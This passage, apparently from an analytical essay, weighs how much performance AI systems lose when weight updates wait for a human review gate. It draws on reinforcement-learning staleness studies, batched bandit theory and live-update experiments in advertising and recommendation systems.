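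Notes are less useful for work that is hard to describe in words. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten million hold about six hours, and eight months would take ten billion. If text and sound are enough to represent the work, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of it. An AI video editor that needs to see the screen would fill a million-token context within half an hour. Updating its weights overnight could help a good deal, if it can learn from so little footage.

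Most professional judgement builds up more slowly. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes a hypothetical law firm whose model updates its weights on every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to a draft. The model needs a correction about one client in time for the next day's draft, but it can get that from a note. It learns how the firm's best lawyers reason from years of such corrections, so it would lose little by absorbing them a week late.

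That leaves a fairly narrow group of tasks that need new weights within hours. They include rapid chains of trial and error in which each attempt requires a skill the model cannot write down, and repairs to dangerous behaviour that instructions fail to stop. In June 2025, Greenblatt thought that something other than learning was holding models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, they could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were poor agents or confused. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a failure to learn may now hold them back more often.

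Daniel Kokotajlo expects very fast progress, but even he imagines models being updated in batches along the way. He told Patel that he gave flexible learning on the job a 50% chance by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's median date. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped to write, developers add a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. Weekly rounds leave time for some review, but once the rounds are daily, a person could review little by hand.

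### What safety researchers expect

Specialists disagree about where continual learning is heading. Subramani and Arike surveyed AI safety researchers for their 2026 series on the subject, in what they describe as a fairly low-effort survey. Ten researchers replied, one of whom asked that their answers not be presented, and some questions drew only six or seven responses.

Respondents all answered on the same side of the midpoint on only three of the survey's 18 numerical questions. On one of those, about attacks, everyone expected continual learning to give people more opportunities to train a model into harmful behaviour. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance that continual learners would be widespread within three years, but four of six thought the first AI able to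 do most of the world's jobs would probably be a continual learner.

With so few respondents, a single reply can turn a majority into a minority, so the proportions matter less than the spread of answers. The respondents were also forecasting whether such systems will arrive, which is easier to ask about than how much a week's delay would set them back. One respondent's comment does touch on the delay. They put widespread use within three years at 40%, but would have said about 65% for working prototypes that problems such as cost, reliability or security kept out of general use.

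## How often a model must be refreshed while it learns from feedback

A developer can keep training data on-policy by collecting fresh answers from the newest version of a model after every training step, but doing so only occasionally may be enough. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried several refresh intervals on the same model and reported enough scores to calculate retained shares.

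### Every step, every hundred steps, or never

The researchers started with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The generator wrote answers and the trainer learned from them. At each refresh, the researchers copied the trainer's weights into the generator. Between refreshes, the trainer kept changing while the generator answered with the weights from the last refresh. Similarly, a developer with a review gate trains the next version in private while users talk to the last one released.

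The main training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two answers to the same question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For mathematics, the researchers used a program to compare each final answer with the known solution, then paired a correct answer with a wrong one. For everyday requests, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, they used a separate scoring model to rate the answers, then paired the best with the worst.

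When the researchers never refreshed the generator, the original model wrote all the training answers, which amounts to one batch of experience and one release. Scores on the first three tests in the table are the percentage of mathematics problems solved. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of comparisons the model won, as judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length.

| Test | Untrained | Never refreshed | Every 100 steps | Every 10 steps | Every step |
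|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
| AMC23 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 27.3 | 53.2 | – | 81.6 | 83.1 |

With the untrained model as the frozen system and a refresh at every step as immediate learning, the retained shares without any refresh are

Math500: (53.7 − 47.4) / (58.7 − 47.4) = 56%

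AlpacaEval: (53.2 − 27.3) / (83.1 − 27.3) = 46%

One batch captured about half the gain. Refreshing the model every 100 steps captured 102% of the gain on Math500, and refreshing it every 10 steps captured 97% on AlpacaEval.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Each of the two Math500 scores behind the 102% has a standard error of 1.2 points, which makes the share uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Refreshing every 10 steps gave a lower Math500 score than refreshing every 100, most likely by chance. The general pattern does not hold well on Arena-Hard, another test of answers to open-ended requests, with GPT-4o as judge. The model's score rose from 27.8 to 50.4 with a refresh at every step, but only to 43.0 with a refresh every 10 steps, which retains 67% of the gain. Refreshing every 5 steps retained 97%.

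Lanchantin and colleagues found that the longest interval, a refresh every 100 steps, was also too unstable on everyday requests with the settings they used for them. They trained on only 1,000 prompts, 32 at a time, so they went through the whole set about three times between refreshes.

Fresh answers did not correct a flawed or narrow reward. The scoring model gave longer answers higher scores, and the trained model's answers grew longer. A model trained only on everyday requests, with a refresh at every step, improved from 32.0 to 62.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge. Its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0, and a developer that looked only at AlpacaEval would have released the model without noticing. When the researchers trained on both everyday requests and mathematics, the model reached 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3 on Math500, so the loss was avoidable once someone had noticed it.

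### From training steps to release dates

The runs on everyday requests lasted 1,500 steps, so refreshing every 10 steps meant 150 refreshes. If each refresh required a release, and reviewers approved one release a week, the run would take almost three years. At one release every ten weeks, the pace of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o, it would take 29 years. Refreshing every 100 steps would require only 15 refreshes, or less than four months of weekly releases.

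However, a refresh often doesn't require a release. In this experiment, a checking program and a scoring model rated every answer, with no ratings from users, so a developer could run every refresh in private, like AlphaZero's games against itself, and send only the finished model to review. The gate slows the learning itself only when developers need real use to judge whether an answer was good, as with Patel's video edits or the coding model that Cursor releases every few hours.

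The experiment differs from real-world use in two further ways. The questions and the scoring method stayed the same throughout, so whatever a slow learner missed early on was still worth learning later. The published scores also come from finished models, so they don't reflect the time users would have spent with a weaker version while waiting. Two systems can score the same after a year even though one was worse for most of it.

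### Learning in a few rounds

A developer with a slow review gate will get a few training rounds a year. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares three rounds of DPO with a single offline run from the same initial data. In the iterative version, a preference model learns from the original data which answers people prefer. The model in training then writes new answers, the preference model ranks them, and the cycle repeats. Three rounds beat the offline run at every model size tested.

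The result is puzzling because nobody supplied new human judgements after the start. All the preference model's information about people's preferences came from the original data, and processing data cannot add information to it. The paper suggests that iterative training makes better use of the preferences, which offline DPO learns only indirectly. A developer can get this benefit without releasing anything between rounds. However, the comparison doesn't give a retained share, because it doesn't include an immediate learner.

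Other researchers have begun to treat periodic refreshes as good enough. *Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Lanchantin and colleagues in explaining its choice to train in 20 rounds of 600 steps. The model proposes sequences of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. In each round, it generated eight sequences per shape, other programs predicted properties such as solubility, and the model trained on pairs of sequences ranked by those predictions. Keeping these stages separate let the researchers run the slow prediction programs in large batches.

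One version raised predicted solubility from 0.72 to 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the match to the intended shape barely changed. The researchers did not try refreshing the model at every step, which might have worked better still. Their results are also predictions, as they have not yet made the proteins in a laboratory. In a small preliminary test, they saved and tested the model after every round. When they used a simpler way of combining two goals, the score on one goal fell from the sixth round on, so they could have used a test between rounds to decide when to stop.

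*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a procedure that depends on releases. A developer deploys a model, logs its conversations, and uses the logs to estimate how well the rest of a conversation is likely to go after each possible reply. The developer then trains the model offline to choose better replies, deploys the new version, and repeats the cycle for a number of rounds fixed in advance. Training requires neither simulated users nor a live connection to real ones. Reviewers could examine each new version before deployment without changing the method, but at one release every ten weeks the developer would complete only about five rounds a year.

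### How old the data can be

Developers also have to deal with stale data within a single training run. Long answers can take a while to generate, and expensive machines would sit idle if every update had to wait for the slowest answer. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some machines keep generating answers while others update the weights, so an answer may come from a version of the model that is several updates old.

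*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the age of training data into the part that builds up while the model is still writing an answer and the part that builds up while the finished answer waits in a pool. A strict limit on age keeps the data fresh but makes machines wait, while a loose limit reduces the waiting but lets the data get older. Idle machines cost money, so developers have a strong financial reason to find out how stale the data can be before training suffers.

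Learning from answers written by a slightly older version of the model seems to do no harm. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one version old 55.6%. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives, so the system labels more of them as stale. Anyone comparing fresh and old feedback from users could also mistake the effect of difficulty for the effect of age, since difficult jobs take longer to produce a result.

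The paper also calculates the most that a lag could reduce performance. The model improved by about 0.113% per step, so a copy three steps behind could be at most 3 × 0.113 = 0.34% worse. The same multiplication gives a rough estimate of the effect of a review gate. If CodeBot gets 1% better each week, an average lag of 6.5 days means its users get a model that is a little under 1% worse. This assumes that CodeBot learns as well from old data as from new data.

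That assumption fails when the data is more stale. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes runs of 1,600 steps in which the model was updated 4, 8 or 16 times on each set of answers before producing new ones. Average accuracy fell for every algorithm as the number of updates per set rose from 4 to 16. Even at 16, between 80% and 95% of the tokens passed the researchers' test of whether the current model could have produced them, but the 5% to 20% that failed were enough to lower accuracy.

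*GAC* (2026) shows that how well a model learns from old answers depends on the training method. Its experiments use GRPO, which compares several answers to one question and makes the better ones more likely. With answers generated 16 updates earlier, the paper's corrected version of GRPO averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning tests, against 53.8% with fresh answers. Other methods designed for old data scored four to five points lower. At 32 updates, GRPO without the correction collapsed completely.

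Even much smaller lags can require precautions. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports on training with two, four or eight updates per batch of answers, in models that send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. Stable training needed clipping, which limits how much a batch can change the model. It also needed a method that makes the trainer send each token through the same subnetworks as the earlier version did.

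GRPO collapsed at 32 updates, but Lanchantin and colleagues could wait 100 steps on mathematics. For those runs they used DPO, which can learn from answers that any model wrote, while GRPO works best on answers from the current one. The size of a step also differs between experiments. We can therefore infer little about a safe number of updates for one developer's method from what was safe for another's.

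*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that training on stale samples made results worse with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, but using each fresh sample eight times worked about as well as using it once. PPO has a built-in correction that reduces the influence of samples the current model would no longer produce.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) trained a model on eight generated answers to each problem in a training set and never refreshed them. Splitting the data into large batches gave 157 updates and an average accuracy of 41.9%, while small batches gave 1,259 updates on the same answers and raised accuracy to 44.2%. A second set of runs, each with 4,096 updates, showed that occasional refreshes were still important. A developer waiting for approval could therefore keep training on its existing data for some time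 before it needs answers from a new release.

None of these experiments used feedback that users had given weeks earlier. The answers were old only because the model's weights had changed since it wrote them, and a correct solution to a mathematics problem remains correct. User feedback can also become wrong, for example when a client changes its policy.

### Why a few batches can be enough

Mathematicians have studied the value of frequent updates in a simpler setting, the bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several machines with unknown average payoffs and has to find the best one while losing as little as possible on the others. The usual measure of that loss is regret:

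regret = T × (average payoff of the best option) − (sum of the average payoffs of the options chosen)

where T is the number of decisions.

Suppose a company's assistant can answer a common billing question in two ways. Reply A solves the customer's problem 60% of the time and reply B 50%, but the company doesn't know this. A million customers ask the question over a year, or about 2,740 a day. Each time the assistant gives reply B instead of A, it solves 0.1 fewer problems on average.

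An immediate learner tries both replies equally often. After 800 trials of each, the difference of ten percentage points is about four times its standard error, and the learner switches to A for good. This takes 14 hours and has a regret of 800 × 0.1 = 80 solved problems. A delayed learner collects a week of data and waits three more days for approval. It gives B to half of 27,400 customers, with a regret of 1,370. A frozen system that always gives each reply half the time has a regret of 50,000. Measured in solved problems, the delayed learner's retained share is

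(50,000 − 1,370) / (50,000 − 80) = 97%

The share is so high because the company has to learn only one lesson and can then use it for the rest of the year.

*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies how few batches a learner needs. Its main example is clinical trials, in which doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next. The learner tries two options equally often in each batch, then runs a statistical test. If one option is clearly better, the learner uses it from then on. If neither is clearly better before the last batch, the learner chooses the one with the higher average. This method worked well with very few batches, including in simulations based on data from a real trial.

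Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the result to any number of options. With K options and M batches, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee in the worst case grows roughly as

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The exponent is 1 for a single batch, 2/3 for two, 4/7 for three and 8/15 for four. It approaches 1/2, the value for a learner that updates after every decision. With a million decisions, and ignoring the factor √K, constants and logarithms, regret grows to these sizes:

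| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Learning in four batches performs within a factor of two of learning in a million. In general, the number of batches needed grows only as log log T, where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions, this is about four with base-2 logarithms. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds the same requirement in a harder problem, where the best option depends on the circumstances of each decision.

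The theorem lets the learner choose the size of each batch, and the best sizes are very unequal, so it doesn't show that four evenly spaced releases a year are enough. With three batches and a million decisions, under the formula of Gao and colleagues, the first batch ends after about 2,700 decisions and the second after about 139,000. At 2,740 customers a day, the company would update its assistant after one day, again after seven weeks, and then not for the rest of the year. If one reply is terrible, the first update stops most of the damage, and by the second there is enough data to tell two similar replies apart. Under a gate built on this principle, reviews would be quick just after a launch and slow later on.

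The theorem also covers only the choice between existing options. The company had both replies from the start and needed to find out which worked better. A language model can learn to write a reply it could not have produced before, and what it learns in one round may enable it to write another new reply in the next. Bandit theory does not show that four rounds would be enough for this kind of learning.

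### When the best answer changes

The million decisions in the table also assume that the options' average payoffs never change. Suppose instead that the company changes its billing rules every month, and each change makes the other reply the better one. To keep the example simple, assume that both learners know when the rules change and start testing again that day. The immediate learner then has a regret of 80 twelve times, or 960 in the year. The delayed learner's regret is 12 × 1,370 = 16,440. The frozen system still loses 50,000, because it always gives each reply half the time. The retained share falls to

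(50,000 − 16,440) / (50,000 − 960) = 68%

The review process is no slower than before, but each lesson now has to bring enough benefit within a month to justify learning it, and the delayed learner spends ten days of every month acquiring it.

Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, prove that a learner needs far more batches in the adversarial setting, where payoffs may follow any sequence, including one designed to defeat the learner. With B batches over T decisions, no learner can guarantee a regret below the order of T/B. To match the best guarantee for a learner that updates after every decision, it needs at least the order of √(T/K) batches, where K is the number of options. For a million decisions and two options, ignoring constants, this is about 700 batches, or two a day for a year, whereas four were enough when the payoffs stayed the same.

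Delay has a similarly uneven effect. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies learners that receive each result only after making further decisions. In stable random settings, delay adds to regret. The learner makes some poor choices while waiting for the first results, but results then arrive steadily and the delay does little further harm. At 2,740 customers a day, a three-day delay covers about 8,200 decisions, so the extra regret is of that order over a million decisions.

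In adversarial settings, delay multiplies regret. Joulani and colleagues handle a delay of τ decisions by running τ + 1 separate learners in turn, so that each has its last result before it decides again. Each learner gets only a small part of the experience. If f(n) is the regret of one learner after n decisions without delay, the total is at most

(τ + 1) × f(n / (τ + 1))

When f(n) is √n, this comes to √(τ + 1) × √n. Over a million decisions, a delay of 8,200 decisions raises the guaranteed limit from 1,000 to about 91,000. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether another method could lower this limit when a learner sees only the results of its own choices. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) later studied tasks that involve several decisions in a row. If the learner sees the loss for every option, the paper's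 limit grows as the square root of the sum of the number of tasks and the total delay. For a million tasks with the same delay, the square root is also about 91,000.

Customers are not trying to defeat the assistant, so its regret will usually lie between the two extremes. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) suggests placing a task on this range by counting how often the best option changes. Even with immediate updates, the regret of the paper's learner grows roughly as the square root of one more than that count. A change in payoffs doesn't count if the same option stays best. If both billing replies became less effective over the summer but A remained the better one, the company would have no reason to hurry its next release. If the better reply changed every ten days, the delayed learner would still be testing when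 its answer went out of date, and its retained share would be zero.

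## What outdated weights cost in recommendation and advertising systems

How often the best answer changes depends on the task. Companies that choose videos, posts and ads for their users have measured this the longest, because some of their models already update their weights within minutes. A ranking model predicts how likely a user is to click on each item, and the system uses the predictions to decide what to show. The user then clicks or doesn't, which gives the company a labelled training example without anyone judging the answer.

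Users' interests and the items to be ranked also change quickly. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a ranking system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in *Monolith*. They say a user's interests can shift within a minute, whereas language barely changes over centuries. *Lambda Learner* (Ramanath, Salomatin and colleagues, 2021) reports that a new advertising campaign on LinkedIn can reach thousands of views in a few minutes, so the model has to rank ads that didn't exist when its last training run began.

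Very small improvements in these predictions earn money. The usual measure is AUC, the chance (in percent) that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing scores 50. *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (Su, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that raised AUC by only 0.09% in offline tests at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. With real users, the model raised the click-through rate by 2.60% and lowered the price advertisers paid per click by 1.34%. A company that sees such returns will work hard to avoid losing a tenth of a percent of AUC to old weights.

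### Five hours, one hour, half an hour

Monolith keeps training while people use it, and copies the new weights to the machines that serve users. To find out how often it needs to copy them, Liu and colleagues used seven days of public ad-click data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and divided the last two into equal slices. For each slice in turn, the model predicted the clicks and then trained on them. They tried 10, 50 and 100 slices, which correspond to updates about every five hours, every hour and every half-hour. For comparison, they tested a model trained only on the first five days.

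| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

If half-hourly updating counts as immediate and 79.43 as the frozen score, the retained shares are

5 hours: (79.66 − 79.43) / (79.80 − 79.43) = 62%

1 hour: (79.78 − 79.43) / (79.80 − 79.43) = 95%

A five-hour interval therefore gives up more than a third of the benefit, although that is only 0.14 points of AUC. Shortening the interval from one hour to half an hour gained 0.02 points, not much more than the variation the researchers report for each score. They conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but by their figures a company that updated hourly would lose almost nothing.

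The updated models also trained on up to two more days of clicks than the frozen model, so some of their advantage may come from having more data rather than newer data. This affects comparisons between update intervals much less, because all three updated models trained on the same clicks.

Liu and colleagues also ran a seven-day live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. On each day, the model trained on live data had an AUC 14% to 18% higher than the batch-trained model. The gap was far larger than in the experiment with Criteo's data, where two days of updates improved AUC by about half a percent. But the paper doesn't say how old the batch-trained model was, so we can't calculate how much AUC is lost per hour or day of delay.

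### The parts that can wait

A ranking model has two kinds of weights. Embedding tables store a short list of numbers for each user, video or ad. The dense weights, which all users share, belong to a neural network that combines these lists into a prediction. ByteDance copies changed table entries to its serving machines about every minute but refreshes the dense weights only once a day, when traffic is lowest. Liu and colleagues observed no conspicuous loss from the older dense weights. They explain that a batch of clicks changes only the table entries for the users and items in it, while the dense weights are trained on everyone's behaviour and change slowly.

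The division also saves a lot of copying. If 100,000 entries of 4 kilobytes change in a minute, ByteDance has to send 400 megabytes, whereas a full model takes up several terabytes. The division also suggests where to put a review gate. A company could test the shared network for most of a day while the individual entries continued to update. But those entries also affect what people see, and nobody would have reviewed them.

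ByteDance saves a copy of its training servers' weights once a day, so a server that fails can lose a day of updates. Liu and colleagues had expected to need more frequent copies, but found that daily ones caused almost no loss of quality. They explain that if 1,000 servers share the weights and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly across the servers, each failure loses a day's feedback from 15,000 people, or 0.01% of the 150 million user-days in that period. We can infer very little from such rare and scattered losses about a gate that would hold back everyone's updates for a day.

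LinkedIn's Lambda Learner divides its model in a similar way. A large general model learns what holds across users and ads, and engineers retrain it every few days. Small linear models for individual ads, campaigns and advertisers adjust its predictions, and these update within minutes. They can do so without going back over old data. For a single weight w, the method chooses the value that minimises

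error on the new batch + (δ/2) × H × (w − w_old)²

where H measures how firmly the earlier data fixed the old weight. The factor δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, makes old data count for a little less after every update.

As a rough illustration, suppose each new view of an ad has the same influence and each earlier view counts for 95% as much. If an ad has 1,000 earlier views, a batch of 50 new ones moves its weight 50 / (950 + 50) = 5% of the way towards the value that fits the batch best. With 50 earlier views, the same batch moves the weight 50 / (47.5 + 50) = 51% of the way. The system therefore learns fastest about the newest ads, for which the general model has the least data. After LinkedIn deployed the system, engagement with new advertisers rose by 1.76% and the platform's revenue by 2.59%. Existing advertisers saw modest improvements.

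These quick updates only approximate full retraining on all the data. Ramanath and colleagues replayed several weeks of ad clicks to find out when speed makes up for the approximation. They treated full retraining with no delay as the upper limit on accuracy. The quick method began to do better when full retraining arrived 8 hours late, and it did clearly better at delays of 16 and 24 hours. In practice, preparing the data and retraining took LinkedIn between 8 and 24 hours. A full update can therefore be worth waiting for, but at LinkedIn only if the wait was shorter than about 8 hours. The researchers rescaled their accuracy scores for confidentiality, so the size of the loss on either side of that point is unknown.

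### Minutes, hours and weeks

Even without a review gate, sending updated weights to the machines that serve them takes time. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes models of up to 200 terabytes, which companies train on one group of machines and serve from another. In a ByteDance system, more than 10% of the embedding tables changed within ten minutes. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a typical network link takes over 26 minutes, so the next round of changes would be ready before the last one had arrived.

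Their system, LiveUpdate, updates the model at three speeds. The serving machines use their idle processors to train a small correction to the tables from recent clicks, and apply it immediately. Every hour they also receive a full set of weights from the main training machines, because errors in the local corrections build up. Full retraining can follow after days or weeks, for example when engineers change the model's design. In a two-hour test on ByteDance data, the local corrections usually beat the standard method, which transfers every changed weight. Their lead began to shrink after 45 minutes and recovered after the hourly transfer of full weights.

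With updates every ten minutes, LiveUpdate scored 0.12% higher than the standard method on the ByteDance data, while a model that never updated scored 1.29% lower. On two public datasets, the model without updates lost 0.19% and 2.24%. The larger loss was on Criteo, the dataset Liu and colleagues used, where two days without updates lowered AUC by only about half a percent. I would not read the 2.24% as the effect of an hour's delay, which can hardly do more than four times as much damage as two days without updates. Yu and colleagues started from a day-one checkpoint, while Liu and colleagues had first trained on five days of clicks, and a model with as little training as Yu's gains from almost any extra data.

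The financial claims need even more caution. Yu and colleagues cite studies from ByteDance and the Chinese technology company Tencent in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%. From these they estimate that LiveUpdate could raise revenue by 1.60% to 4.11%, but they did not measure revenue. One of the researchers works at ByteDance, which also helped fund the project. ByteDance offers Monolith to other businesses as part of BytePlus Recommend, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that fresh weights are valuable.

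### Fresh histories and ageing weights

A company can also give a model fresh inputs without changing its weights, much as notes can give a language model new information. Pinterest's ranking models, for example, receive an item's recent click rate as an input, so if the rate rises this morning, the models can use the new figure without further training.

In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) tested how much ageing weights still matter when the inputs are fresh. Their model ranks ads in a bidding system that handles roughly 100,000 requests a second on its largest advertising surface. Once a day, one part of the model condenses up to a year of each active user's history into eight lists of numbers. To choose an ad, another part combines these lists with up to 240 of the user's latest events. The model can therefore respond to what someone did a few minutes ago without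 updating its weights.

The researchers measured accuracy by normalized entropy, which divides the model's prediction error by the error from predicting the average click rate every time, so lower scores are better. The new model scored 0.7146 and the company's previous ranker 0.7204, a relative improvement of 0.81%. In a seven-day live test, advertisers received 4.65% more value from sales and other results for the same budget, and clicks rose by 2.96%. A reverse test a month after deployment confirmed the gains.

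To decide how often to update the model, Ploshkin and colleagues fixed its weights and tested it on single days that began between zero and four days after the newest training data. They kept the users' histories and the condensed lists up to date throughout. Even so, the model's advantage over the production system shrank in an almost straight line, by about 0.05 percentage points a day. Compared with the total gain, this is

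0.05 / 0.81 = 6% a day

or about a quarter of the gain over four days.

The 0.81% compares the model with an older design instead of a frozen copy of itself, so the 6% is not a retained share. The 6% is also approximate, because the 0.81% comes from a three-day test that began a day after training ended. The advantage with perfectly fresh weights may have been slightly larger, which would make the daily loss a slightly smaller share of it.

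The company now trains the model further every day, using clicks from the previous three days. Because data preparation, training and deployment take time, the newest data is one to two days old when the model uses it. Adding two days of review would make it three to four days old, which is still within the range the researchers tested. The extra loss would be about 0.10 percentage points, or 12% of the gain. If the live benefit fell in proportion, which nobody has checked, advertisers would lose a little over half a percent of the value they receive.

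With weekly batches and three days of approval, the data would be up to ten days old. The experiment did not measure what happens after the fourth day, so the effect of longer delays is a guess. If the decline continued in a straight line, the whole advantage would disappear after about 16 days. The decline might instead slow down, since some of what the model has learned about people and products should stay true for months, or speed up at the start of a holiday season.

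Ploshkin and colleagues don't separate the causes that make weights become outdated even when user histories are fresh. One likely reason is that a history shows what one user has done, but not how everyone else is responding to an ad that appeared yesterday. The model learns this from other people's clicks and stores it in its weights.

### Slower decay and planned delays

Some weights go out of date much more slowly. Su and colleagues first trained Pinterest's embedding tables on past behaviour, then fine-tuned them along with the rest of the ranking model on three months of recent data. The tables improved AUC by 0.09% when the first stage used data from immediately before the fine-tuning period, by 0.04% when that data was three months older, and not at all when it was six months older. They lost a little over half their benefit in the first three months, or roughly 0.6% a day, about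 a tenth of the rate in the test by Ploshkin and colleagues.

The comparison is loose, because the gains are rounded to a single digit and the later fine-tuning gave the old tables some new information. But the difference is large enough to matter for gate design. If the decay were steady, Pinterest would lose under a tenth of the tables' benefit during two weeks of testing, while the same delay could greatly reduce the performance of weights that have to reflect yesterday's ads.

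A model can also learn to work with a delay that its developers know about in advance. Two of the researchers behind X-split Argus also contributed to *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Russian search company Yandex. It describes a process that takes about a day to collect and clean the records of user behaviour, and another day to summarise each user's history and distribute the results. During training, the team hid the last two days of events from the part of the model that writes the summaries, so the rest of the model could learn how far to rely on an old summary and how far on the user's latest events.

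This design recovered between 72% and 80% of the quality of a model that reads the full history at every request, which would be too expensive to run. The shortfall comes both from what the summaries leave out and from their age. Yandex refreshes a summary when the user clicks an ad, and updates less active users' summaries once a week. In live tests, the design raised revenue by 2.26% in search advertising and 0.43% on Yandex's wider advertising network.

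*When to Retrain* (2026) compares retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining whenever the data appears to have changed. The fixed schedule was more robust when updates took a long time to reach users. This is probably because a system that waits for signs of change starts late, and a slow release process delays its update further. A company with a long review might therefore do better to start new training runs on a fixed schedule than to wait until performance drops.

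### What fast updating costs

Continuous training has drawbacks that an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that it depends on a live stream of data and frequent deployments, so infrastructure failures affect it more. It can also slow the development of better models, because a team comparing four experimental models with a baseline and a control has to keep six sets of machines training at once. The paper advises against continuous training for an immature system, since the time might be better spent improving the model.

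Small updates can reduce computing costs, though. At the food-delivery company Grubhub, a typical retraining job spent three hours learning from 30 days of data, on a machine that cost $12 an hour. According to *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (2021), running it daily cost about $1,080 a month, most of it spent on data that the model had already processed. An incremental update trains only on the new data, which saves money even if the company releases the updated model no sooner.

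Incremental learning can also be more accurate for reasons unrelated to freshness. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) compares a model that learned from each new day's data with one retrained from scratch every day on the previous week. Both received daily updates, but the incremental model did better on several days because it had learned from a longer history, so a few days of corrupted data affected it less. When a company reports that online learning beats batch training, some of the difference may come from this longer history, a benefit developers can also get when each update must pass a review gate.

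Very recent feedback is often incomplete. Liu and colleagues point out that someone may buy a product several days after seeing it recommended. Until then, their record looks the same as an uninterested person's. LinkedIn's fast system waits for a limited time before it treats a view as ignored, so it misses later clicks that its slower offline process can count. Waiting longer would catch more of these clicks but cost more. When people buy three days after seeing a recommendation, a model that updates every minute has no real advantage over one that updates every few hours.

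The fastest systems leave little time for testing before release. In *WeiPS*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2020) describe a ranking system at the Chinese social network Weibo that starts serving users with new weights within seconds. They acknowledge that testing a model before release normally protects its quality, but say that it adds delay and no longer suits a model that changes every few seconds. They call for new kinds of evaluation and ways to return to an earlier version. Their system monitors its performance after each update and can revert if something goes wrong, so a bad update reaches users before anyone catches it.

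### What carries over to assistants

An advertising company can reasonably accept the risk of a bad update. If the update ranks ads poorly for a few minutes, the company loses some clicks and rolls it back. A general assistant can do harm in those minutes that a rollback can't undo. Small improvements also matter more to an advertising platform, which earns a little money from each of billions of predictions and so notices a change of a tenth of a percent. Someone who uses an assistant a few dozen times a day wouldn't notice that difference, but they would notice if the assistant failed at a task every time because a software library had changed.

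An assistant also has few close equivalents to the fast-changing entries in an embedding table. Most of its general skill is in weights that all users share. In ByteDance's recommendation system, the shared weights could be a day old without visible harm, though nobody reported what would happen after a week. An assistant can often rely on notes for facts that change faster. A ranking model has no comparable way to look up an ad's audience, beyond the counts and histories that engineers have built into its inputs.

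Assistants also get feedback that is harder to learn from than clicks, which are crude but arrive within seconds and mean much the same thing each time. When CodeBot suggests a change to a program, the team may accept it in a minute and discover a bug in it a month later. An assistant that updated its weights every half-hour would mostly learn what people accept at first sight.

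## How fast language models go out of date, and whether memory can cover the wait

Most of what a language model has learned stays true for years. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the rest goes out of date. They trained models with one and three billion weights on 114 roughly monthly snapshots of the public web, in order from May 2013 to July 2024, then tested each month's version on pages from that month, earlier months and later ones. Their main score was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that a model leaves open at each point in a text, so lower is better.

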